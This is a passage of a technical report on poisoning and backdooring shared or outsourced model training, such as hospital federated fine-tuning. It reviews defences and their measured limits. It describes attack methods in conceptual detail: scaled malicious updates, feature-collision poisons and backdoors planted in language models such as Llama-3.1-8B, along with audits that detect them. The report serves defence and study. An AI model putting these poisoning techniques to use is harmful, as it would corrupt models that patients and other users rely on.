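| 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

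Relabelling worked better with three hostile participants than with five. The three happened to hold 64% of all the circles, while the five held only 21%, so the share of poisoned data explains the damage better than the number of hostile participants. Among the hospitals, a specialist clinic with most of the cases of a rare disease therefore has far more influence over how the model diagnoses that disease than you would expect from one of ten participants.

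The backdoor's success depended on the number of marked drawings. It hardly affected accuracy, so routine testing would have missed it. With one hostile participant, 242 marked drawings had almost no effect, although a few dozen examples had been enough to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. The frozen extractor probably explains much of the difference, because the head could use the mark only as far as existing features responded to it. The success rate was still rising when training stopped, so it might have been higher after a longer run.

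Each row comes from one run per attack, and the hostile participants differ from row to row. The poisons were also crude, and the attackers didn't use the extractor to design them, although everyone in the experiment had it. The results therefore show what an attacker can do just by taking part, but not what knowledge of the checkpoint would add.

### Sending a false update

A participant that controls its own software can send a false update instead of altering its data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce a gradient of 50, but a participant that writes the update by hand can enter 50.

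*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* describes an attack that uses the averaging step to replace the shared model with the attacker's. If ten hospitals count equally, the server divides each update by ten, so a malicious hospital can compensate by multiplying its update by ten. Near the end of training, the honest updates are small and do little to offset it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks on federated learning, add that participants usually don't know how many others there are or how the server scales the average, so the attacker has to estimate how much to enlarge its update.

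*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies hostile participants who never communicate with one another. Each knows its own data, its training code and the shared models it has received, but not the other participants' updates or how the server combines them. Each attacker computes an honest update, then shifts it in the opposite direction, using past changes in the shared model to judge how far to shift it.

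In one of their experiments, 50 participants, 10 of them hostile, trained a network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the network's accuracy over the last tenth of the training rounds.

| How the server combined the updates | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| Average without the most extreme values | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Median of each weight | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| MultiKrum | 81.6% | 59.6% |
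| FLTrust, which uses clean examples held by the server | 80.2% | 71.4% |

With a plain average, the network ended up guessing. FLTrust limited the loss to about 9 points, against 22 for MultiKrum, but it requires the server to hold some of its own data. Mouri and colleagues object that this goes against a basic principle of federated learning, although organisers who have already fine-tuned a model centrally may have suitable examples left over.

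These are gradient attacks, so the results don't apply to a hospital that can only submit scans. They do show how much the risk depends on the software each participant runs. If the hospitals could guarantee that every update came from honest training on actual files, the attacker would again have to craft poisoned files.

### How many participants could be hostile

Shejwalkar and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion about attacks that lower overall accuracy. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's team considers 0.1% a realistic upper limit for participants with poisoned data. It sets the limit at 0.01% for participants sending false updates, because the attacker must break into each of their devices.

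The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, and the server chose 25 to 50 of them in each round. When the server used a plain average of the updates and 0.1% of participants supplied poisoned data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a dataset of shopping records. When 0.01% sent false updates instead, accuracy fell to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on the shopping records. The nine-point loss on the shopping records is hard to call negligible, but simple limits on the updates reduced the damage to a point or less. For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the loss from false updates is given as 10 points in the paper's introduction and about 2 in its results section, so those figures are best left aside.

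The main protection is that hostile participants are rarely selected. If 0.1% of participants are hostile and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about one round in 20 includes any of them. Updates from honest participants in the other rounds can repair the damage.

A group of ten hospitals doesn't have this protection, because all of them take part in every round and a single hostile one makes up 10% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat such groups separately, and report that poisoned data had no effect in a simulated group of 50 organisations, even when updates were combined by a plain average. They dismiss the threat of false updates in this setting because banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. An attacker would have to break into an organisation's systems and keep that access, or persuade the organisation to risk a lawsuit.

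Their experiment doesn't quite match the case of a hostile hospital. They assumed that the poisons come from customers or patients, whose data an honest organisation then trains on, and they left correctly labelled poisons to future work. They also measured only overall accuracy, which barely changed when Perifanis and Pavlidis planted their backdoor. A contract makes cheating less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage if a hospital cheats anyway. It is also a weaker deterrent when secure aggregation prevents the other participants from finding out who cheated.

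Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out attackers who know the model's weights but can only poison data. They reason that an attacker must break into a device to see the weights, and that anyone who has done so would send false updates instead. But when training starts from a public model, an attacker can get the starting weights without breaking into a device. This report concerns such attackers, and the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues don't cover them.

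The two studies disagree mainly about the attacker's share of the participants. In *XFED*, the attacker controls 20% of them, which is 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues think realistic for false updates. That is hard to believe for a keyboard used by a billion people, but more plausible for a group of ten hospitals, where the attacker would need to control only two.

### Split networks, contractors and hosted services

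Several machines can also split a network's layers between them. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* describes how one operator planted a backdoor in the whole model while knowing only the starting weights and seeing none of the training text.

A contractor who runs the training doesn't need to poison the client's data. They have the checkpoint, the data and every later version of the weights, and they choose the optimiser and the order of the examples. They can edit the weights directly or train the finished model a little further on their own examples, as the server did in the experiment by Zhu, Dai and colleagues. Controlling only the checkpoint may be enough, as it is for the attacker in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), who tampers with a language model before the victim fine-tunes it. The client can test the returned model, but ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they happen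 to include the trigger.

A labelling contractor has much less power. It sees the examples and may know which public model the client will use, but it doesn't see the weights once fine-tuning starts. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker knew more, since it used the current weights at each step to choose which labels to change. The client can also have someone else relabel a sample of the contractor's work.

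Hosted fine-tuning services keep the weights on their own machines. The customer uploads a dataset and uses the finished model over the internet. The service can do anything a contractor can, and a third party's poisons may arrive in the customer's upload. Sometimes the customer is the attacker, and He and colleagues list several studies in which someone controls the entire fine-tuning dataset but has no access to the model. If the service's base model is proprietary, a hostile hospital can't download it to test poisons on.

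### Would it help to conceal the base model?

In that last case, the hospitals could take the easy precaution of not telling contributors which checkpoint they use. This would help most if they pool their scans and freeze the feature extractor. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded against 85% of targets when the attacker knew the extractor and 8.5% when the attacker didn't. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that one of their attacks did less damage when the attacker had prepared it on a network with the wrong architecture.

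But an attacker can guess. Suppose there are five equally likely public extractors and the attacker bets on one of them. Using the benchmark's figures, the chance of success is

$$0.2\times 85\%+0.8\times 8.5\%\approx 24\%$$

With only two candidates, it is about 47%. The list of candidates may well be short because, as Shafahi and colleagues observed, people tend to reuse the same few networks. The attacker can also make poisons that work on several candidates at once, though they are less effective on each.

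The hospitals could make the feature extractor harder to guess by fine-tuning the whole public model on scans that no contributor has seen before freezing it. An attacker with the public version would then have only an approximation of the real extractor. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection this gives. Zhu's poisons, which surrounded the target at several depths of the network, often still worked after full fine-tuning, so a short private stage might not change the features enough to stop them.

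In federated fine-tuning, the model's weights can hardly be kept secret from participants, who need them to compute updates. In split training, each operator likewise needs the weights of its own part of the model. Gensyn considers it realistic to assume that an attacker in split training knows the base model, because companies don't give proprietary models to outsiders to train.

Concealing the base model would protect a language model even less. The contributor in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* extracted other people's questions without knowing the base model, and Souly and colleagues used 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights are not public. An attacker who can write out the behaviour they want does not need the checkpoint. The main exception is subliminal learning from number sequences, which works far better when the attacker's model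 and the victim's share a base.

However, keeping the checkpoint secret from the hospitals prevents them from checking where it came from, so they have to trust the organiser not to have chosen one that someone has tampered with.

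## Defences when nobody can inspect all the data

Hospitals that can't hide their base model can still limit the effect of poisoned data on it, or test the finished model for damage. Their options depend on how much of the data someone can inspect. The table starts with the defences that need the most access.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Does it work when data stay with their owners? |
|---|---|---|
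| Range checks | Every example | Only if each owner runs them honestly |
| Clipping each example's gradient | The gradient of every example | Only if each owner does it honestly |
| Limits on participants' updates | Each participant's update | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides the updates |
| Separate models that vote | One model for each portion of the data | Yes |
| Testing on trusted data | The model, its earlier versions and some clean examples | Yes |
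| Comparing with the public checkpoint | Answers from both models | Yes |

### Range checks

An input range check rejects any file with values that a real scan can't contain. It takes almost no effort and removes the crudest poisons, such as the abnormal pictures that caused most of the damage in one of Lu and colleagues' tests.

A picture can have ordinary pixels but unusual features, so the hospitals can also run each scan through the public extractor and reject it if its feature vector is too long. If they train only the head, this limits the size of each scan's gradient. With a one-output head, the gradient is never longer than the feature vector, so rejecting scans with feature vectors longer than R also keeps every gradient within R. In the one-weight example, a limit of this kind raised the number of poisons needed from 19 to 111. If the hospitals also train other layers, the check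 doesn't limit the gradients for those layers.

To choose R, the hospitals need some scans they trust, because poisoned scans would otherwise widen the range. A low limit may reject clean scans from an older machine or an unusual patient.

Neither check stops a feature-collision poison, which has normal pixels and almost the same features as a real patient's scan. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakness in more elaborate filters. One, RONI, rejects an example if training on it makes the model less accurate. It stopped some indiscriminate attacks but not newer targeted ones, which hardly affect accuracy. A later version looks for changes in the prediction the attacker wants to alter, but the defender has to know which prediction that is. Both versions also take a lot of computation.

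In federated fine-tuning, each hospital would have to check its own scans, and a hostile one could simply skip the check.

### Clipping each example's gradient

The hospitals can instead accept every scan and limit its influence on training. The software computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise, and takes the average:

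$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\text{noise}\right)$$

This method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), was meant to protect privacy by hiding the effect of any single example on the model. Clipping alone already limits poisons. Suppose they make up a share α of the batch, and the clean gradients, after clipping, have an average of length m. The poisons add at most αC to the combined gradient, while the clean examples add (1 − α)m. The poisons can therefore cancel a step only if

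$$\alpha C\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,m\qquad\text{or}\qquad C\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,m$$

At α = 0.01, C has to be at least 99m for the poisons to cancel the clean gradient. With C = 1 and m = 0.3, which might describe early training, they can cancel only about 3% of it. The required multiple of m is lower in a batch with more poisons, and is about 20 when three of 64 examples are poisons.

The protection weakens as the network learns, because m shrinks. Once m falls to about 0.01 in this example, the poisons can stop training. By then the network has usually learned most of what the clean examples can teach it, but this isn't guaranteed. For a linear head with weights w, and with w* as the best weights for the clean data, convexity gives

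$$L(w)-L(w^{*})\;\le\;m\,\lVert w-w^{*}\rVert$$

where L is the clean training loss and no clean gradient is long enough to clip. If poisons hold the head where m is 1/99 and w is 5 units from w*, the extra loss is at most 0.05, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing between two labels. At a distance of 100 units, the limit is about 1.01, so the head could be useless.

The bound also offers little protection against a targeted attack, which doesn't need to cancel the clean gradient. Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack. The attacker in their test knew the model and its weights. The victim trained the model on clean data, then retrained it on the same data with one poison added. The table gives the attack's success rate and, in brackets, how much of its original accuracy the model lost.

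| Model and data | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, shopping records | 46.6% | 9.3% (under 10%) | 9.0% (under 10%) |
| Small neural network, pictures of clothes | – | 1.3% (4%) | 0% (under 10%) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 21.0% (48%) | 21.2% (15%) |

On the shopping records, clipping alone raised the average number of poisons needed from about one to five, but an attacker who could add several poisons still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Strong noise cut success to 7% for logistic regression and 0% for a neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, respectively. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays the same size while the clean gradients shrink, so the noise eventually outweighs them. They suggest scaling the noise to the recent size of the gradients, although this would remove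 the privacy guarantee.

An organisation that starts from a public checkpoint can apply DP-SGD only to its own fine-tuning. When Hong and colleagues did this with the shopping records, one poison succeeded 18% of the time instead of 47%, and several succeeded 62% of the time instead of 100%. Using DP-SGD only for pre-training gave similar protection against one poison (17%), but several poisons still succeeded every time. The hospitals could therefore benefit from a checkpoint whose developer had used DP-SGD, though results from a simple model of shopping records are weak evidence about fine-tuning an image network.

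Clipping had mixed results against indiscriminate attacks. Hong and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell dresses from coats and added 40 poisons for every 100 clean pictures. When the poisons had randomly changed labels, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack, the best clipping limits didn't help, and a tighter one raised the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. The bound may explain why clipping has trouble at this poisoning rate, since the poisons can cancel a step once C is 2.5 times m. The stronger attack's poisons were also unrealistic, because 3,970 of the 4,320 were the same picture of a coat.

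*Amulet* (2025) tested DP-SGD on a model with three billion weights. DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records and reduced accuracy by less than eight points. With 3,367 poisoned records, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, as often as it did without a defence. This fits the privacy guarantee, which is strong for one record but weaker for larger groups of records. *Amulet* also cites work in which private training made models more vulnerable to poisoning, so it may not help in every setting.

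Like *Abstract Gradient Training*, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a guarantee instead of testing particular attacks. The method bounds the weights that any attacker could produce by changing a limited number of examples, and it works with ordinary SGD or Adam training. In the retinal-scan test from *Abstract Gradient Training*, raising the clipping parameter could increase the guaranteed accuracy but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

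Clipping each example's gradient usually takes more memory than computing one gradient for the whole batch. It also works only if the person running the training software applies it. In federated fine-tuning, a hostile participant, such as a hospital, can leave its own gradients unclipped, and the server receives only the total.

### Limiting each participant's update

The server can apply the same limit to each hospital's whole update. If one of ten equal hospitals is hostile, α is 0.1, and the hostile hospital can cancel a step only if C is at least 9m. This bound is much weaker than the one for 1% of examples, but it holds whether the hospital alters its scans or fabricates its update directly.

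Other rules discard or outvote unusual updates. One of them, MultiKrum, removed almost all of one kind of poison but almost none of another in tests by Bouaziz and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues point out that many such rules guarantee only that the combined update lies within some distance of the honest average. If the honest average has length 0.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.3, the combined update can still point in the opposite direction. Reversing it becomes easier as training converges and honest updates shrink. False updates are also harder to recognise when hospitals have different patients, because their honest updates vary more.

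A hostile participant can send an exact copy of an honest hospital's update. No rule can distinguish the copy from the original, and that hospital's patients count twice.

These rules take little computation, but they may discard legitimate updates from a hospital with unusual data. In Mouri and colleagues' experiment, they reduced accuracy by four to six points when there was no attack. They also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

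### Separate models that vote

When one model is trained on all the data, a poisoned example can affect every weight. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits this effect by dividing the data into k portions, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a portion using only that example's contents, so adding a poisoned example can't move any other example to a different portion. Each poisoned example can therefore change at most one model and its vote.

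Suppose the hospitals train 50 models, and 31 of them classify a patient's scan as pneumonia while 19 classify it as clear. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 12 by two. Six poisons in six different portions could at most produce a 25–25 tie. If ties count as pneumonia, the prediction withstands any six poisons, and an attacker would need at least seven to change it. In general, for a prediction c with n_c votes, the guaranteed number is

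$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here c′ is the strongest competitor, and t is 1 if a tie would go to c′ and 0 otherwise. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the checkpoint, all the private data and the rule that assigns the portions. Changing an honest example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

The guarantee requires many models, each trained on less data. The table's last column gives the number of added or removed pictures at which half the test pictures still have a correct and guaranteed prediction.

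| Dataset | Training pictures | Portions | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Nine poisons are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. An attack with more than nine might still fail, but the guarantee does not cover it. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) used overlapping portions to increase the share of pictures with a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, without reducing accuracy.

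Good features help much more. Against an attacker who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi could safely learn features from all the CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, then train a linear head on each portion. With 1,000 portions of about 50 pictures each, the vote was 89.0% accurate and typically withstood 392 changed labels. A public checkpoint could supply the features instead. If the checkpoint is untampered, contributors can't affect its features, so the guarantee would also cover poisoned pictures. But Levine and Feizi learned their features from CIFAR-10 itself, and features learned from photographs may suit chest scans less well.

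The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states one condition, that adding the trigger to a test picture doesn't make unpoisoned models misclassify it. Most of the computation goes into training and running k models, though models that share a frozen extractor differ only in their small heads. The method suits classification better than free text, because 50 language models would rarely give exactly the same answer.

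### One vote for each hospital

Secure multiparty computation lets several servers train or run a model on encoded data that none of them can read, so nobody can inspect the examples for poisons. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained one model this way on digits from 20 owners. A single owner with 100 poisons planted a backdoor that worked every time, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%. Their defence, *SafeNet*, uses the division that already exists when owners such as hospitals keep their data separate.

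With SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data and sends it to the servers in encoded form, along with a tenth of its data for validation. The servers discard models with low accuracy on everyone's validation data, and the remaining models vote. A hostile owner can pass this filter by also training on clean data, so the vote provides most of the protection. On the digits, the backdoor never worked when up to nine of the 20 owners were hostile.

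The guarantee depends on how many hospitals are hostile, not on how many poisoned examples they use. If ten hospitals vote 8–2, two hostile ones can't reverse the result, even if they set their models' weights directly. If the vote is 6–4, two hostile hospitals could reverse it, and one could produce a tie.

Chaudhari and colleagues also estimated how many hostile owners the whole system can tolerate. If there are h owners and each honest model makes errors at a rate of at most q, the vote is likely to be right as long as the number of hostile owners is no more than

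$$\frac{h\,(1-2q)}{2\,(1-q)}$$

With ten hospitals, this gives four when q is 10% and three when q is 25%. The formula assumes that honest models make independent errors. Models that start from the same checkpoint may well misread the same difficult scans, so the true number could be lower. The guarantee for an individual vote doesn't depend on this assumption.

In the experiment closest to the hospitals' case, ten owners each held part of CIFAR-10 and trained a head on a frozen ResNet-50 that had been pre-trained on ImageNet. The owners' models averaged 54% accuracy, and a vote among all ten reached 63%, compared with 65% for a single head trained on everyone's data. The vote's guaranteed accuracy fell to 52% with one hostile owner and 40% with two. Voting added no noticeable prediction time, because all the models shared the ResNet-50. In a test with ten separate networks for pictures of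 clothes, each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, but secure training was 39 times faster.

Targets that were already difficult to classify were harder to protect. On the clothing data, one hostile owner could no longer change the prediction for any of the 100 targets that a clean model classified most confidently, but still succeeded with 32% of those it was least sure about. Uneven data can also cause errors. If a specialist clinic has nearly all the cases of a rare disease, the other hospitals' models may outvote it on those patients. Chaudhari and colleagues found that very uneven data lowered accuracy, but the owners could see this during training and choose another method.

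### Testing on trusted data

A simpler defence needs only the model and some scans that no contributor has touched. The hospitals regularly test the model on these scans, save each version, and return to an earlier one if accuracy falls. Early stopping works similarly, but was only a partial remedy in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments. In federated fine-tuning, the server can run the tests if it has trusted scans of its own.

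The size of the test set determines how small a loss the hospitals can notice. With n scans and a true accuracy of a, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 scans and 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a fall to 90% would be clear, while a fall to 94% could easily be chance. With 200 scans, the standard error is 1.5 points.

Going back to an earlier version of the model helps only if that version was saved before the damage. When poisons are mixed into the data from the start, every saved version may be affected, and accuracy may never reach its normal level. The hospitals might not realise that the model should have done better. They can check by retraining the model without each hospital's data in turn, which means ten extra training runs for ten hospitals. If the model improves when one hospital is left out, they have reason to look at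 that hospital's scans. But leaving out an honest hospital with unusual patients could also improve the model.

Ordinary tests can miss a targeted change, because it hardly affects overall accuracy and the hospitals' test set is unlikely to include the one patient the attacker chose. If the model misreads every case of a disease that makes up 1% of the scans, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Testing each disease separately would reveal this, if there are enough trusted cases. An attacker with many targets is easier to notice. When one owner in Chaudhari and colleagues' digit experiment attacked 100 pictures at once, the model trained on everyone's data lost about 10% of its accuracy.

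### Comparing with the public checkpoint

The hospitals can also compare the finished model with the public checkpoint. *Localize-and-Detect* uses this comparison to audit language models that produce a name or sentence chosen by the attacker on a particular task. The auditor needs only answers from both models and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, not the weights or training data.

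In the first stage, the auditor gives the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts for 141 kinds of task, measures how much their next-token predictions differ, and selects the three tasks with the largest differences. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so in the second stage the auditor samples 90 answers per task from each model. The audit flags the fine-tuned model if the same wording appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

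The main test covered 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisons. The audit identified the right task in 56 of them. It did better when the poisoning had worked well, finding 45 of the 53 models that gave the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It flagged one of 30 clean models. An older tool that searches for trigger phrases flagged none of the 18 poisoned models it was tried on, because these attacks have no trigger phrase.

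Generating one model's 90 answers for a task took about two minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Checking all 141 tasks in the second stage took about 31 times as long as checking three and gave worse results, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models. Reading the models' internal states didn't help either, unless the auditor had clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

When the target task wasn't on the audit's list of tasks, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the clean training data covered more of the listed tasks. It identified the target in eight of 12 models when the data covered 20 listed tasks, but in at most two of 12 when it covered 40 or 100. Selecting ten tasks for the second stage instead of three brought this back to eight, but took about three times as much work.

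The hospitals could use this audit on their question-answering model even if every contributor kept its data private. It could detect the model repeatedly recommending a particular clinic if their list included the right kind of question. It is much less likely to detect that the model has become worse at medicine, because wrong answers on many subjects needn't share any wording.
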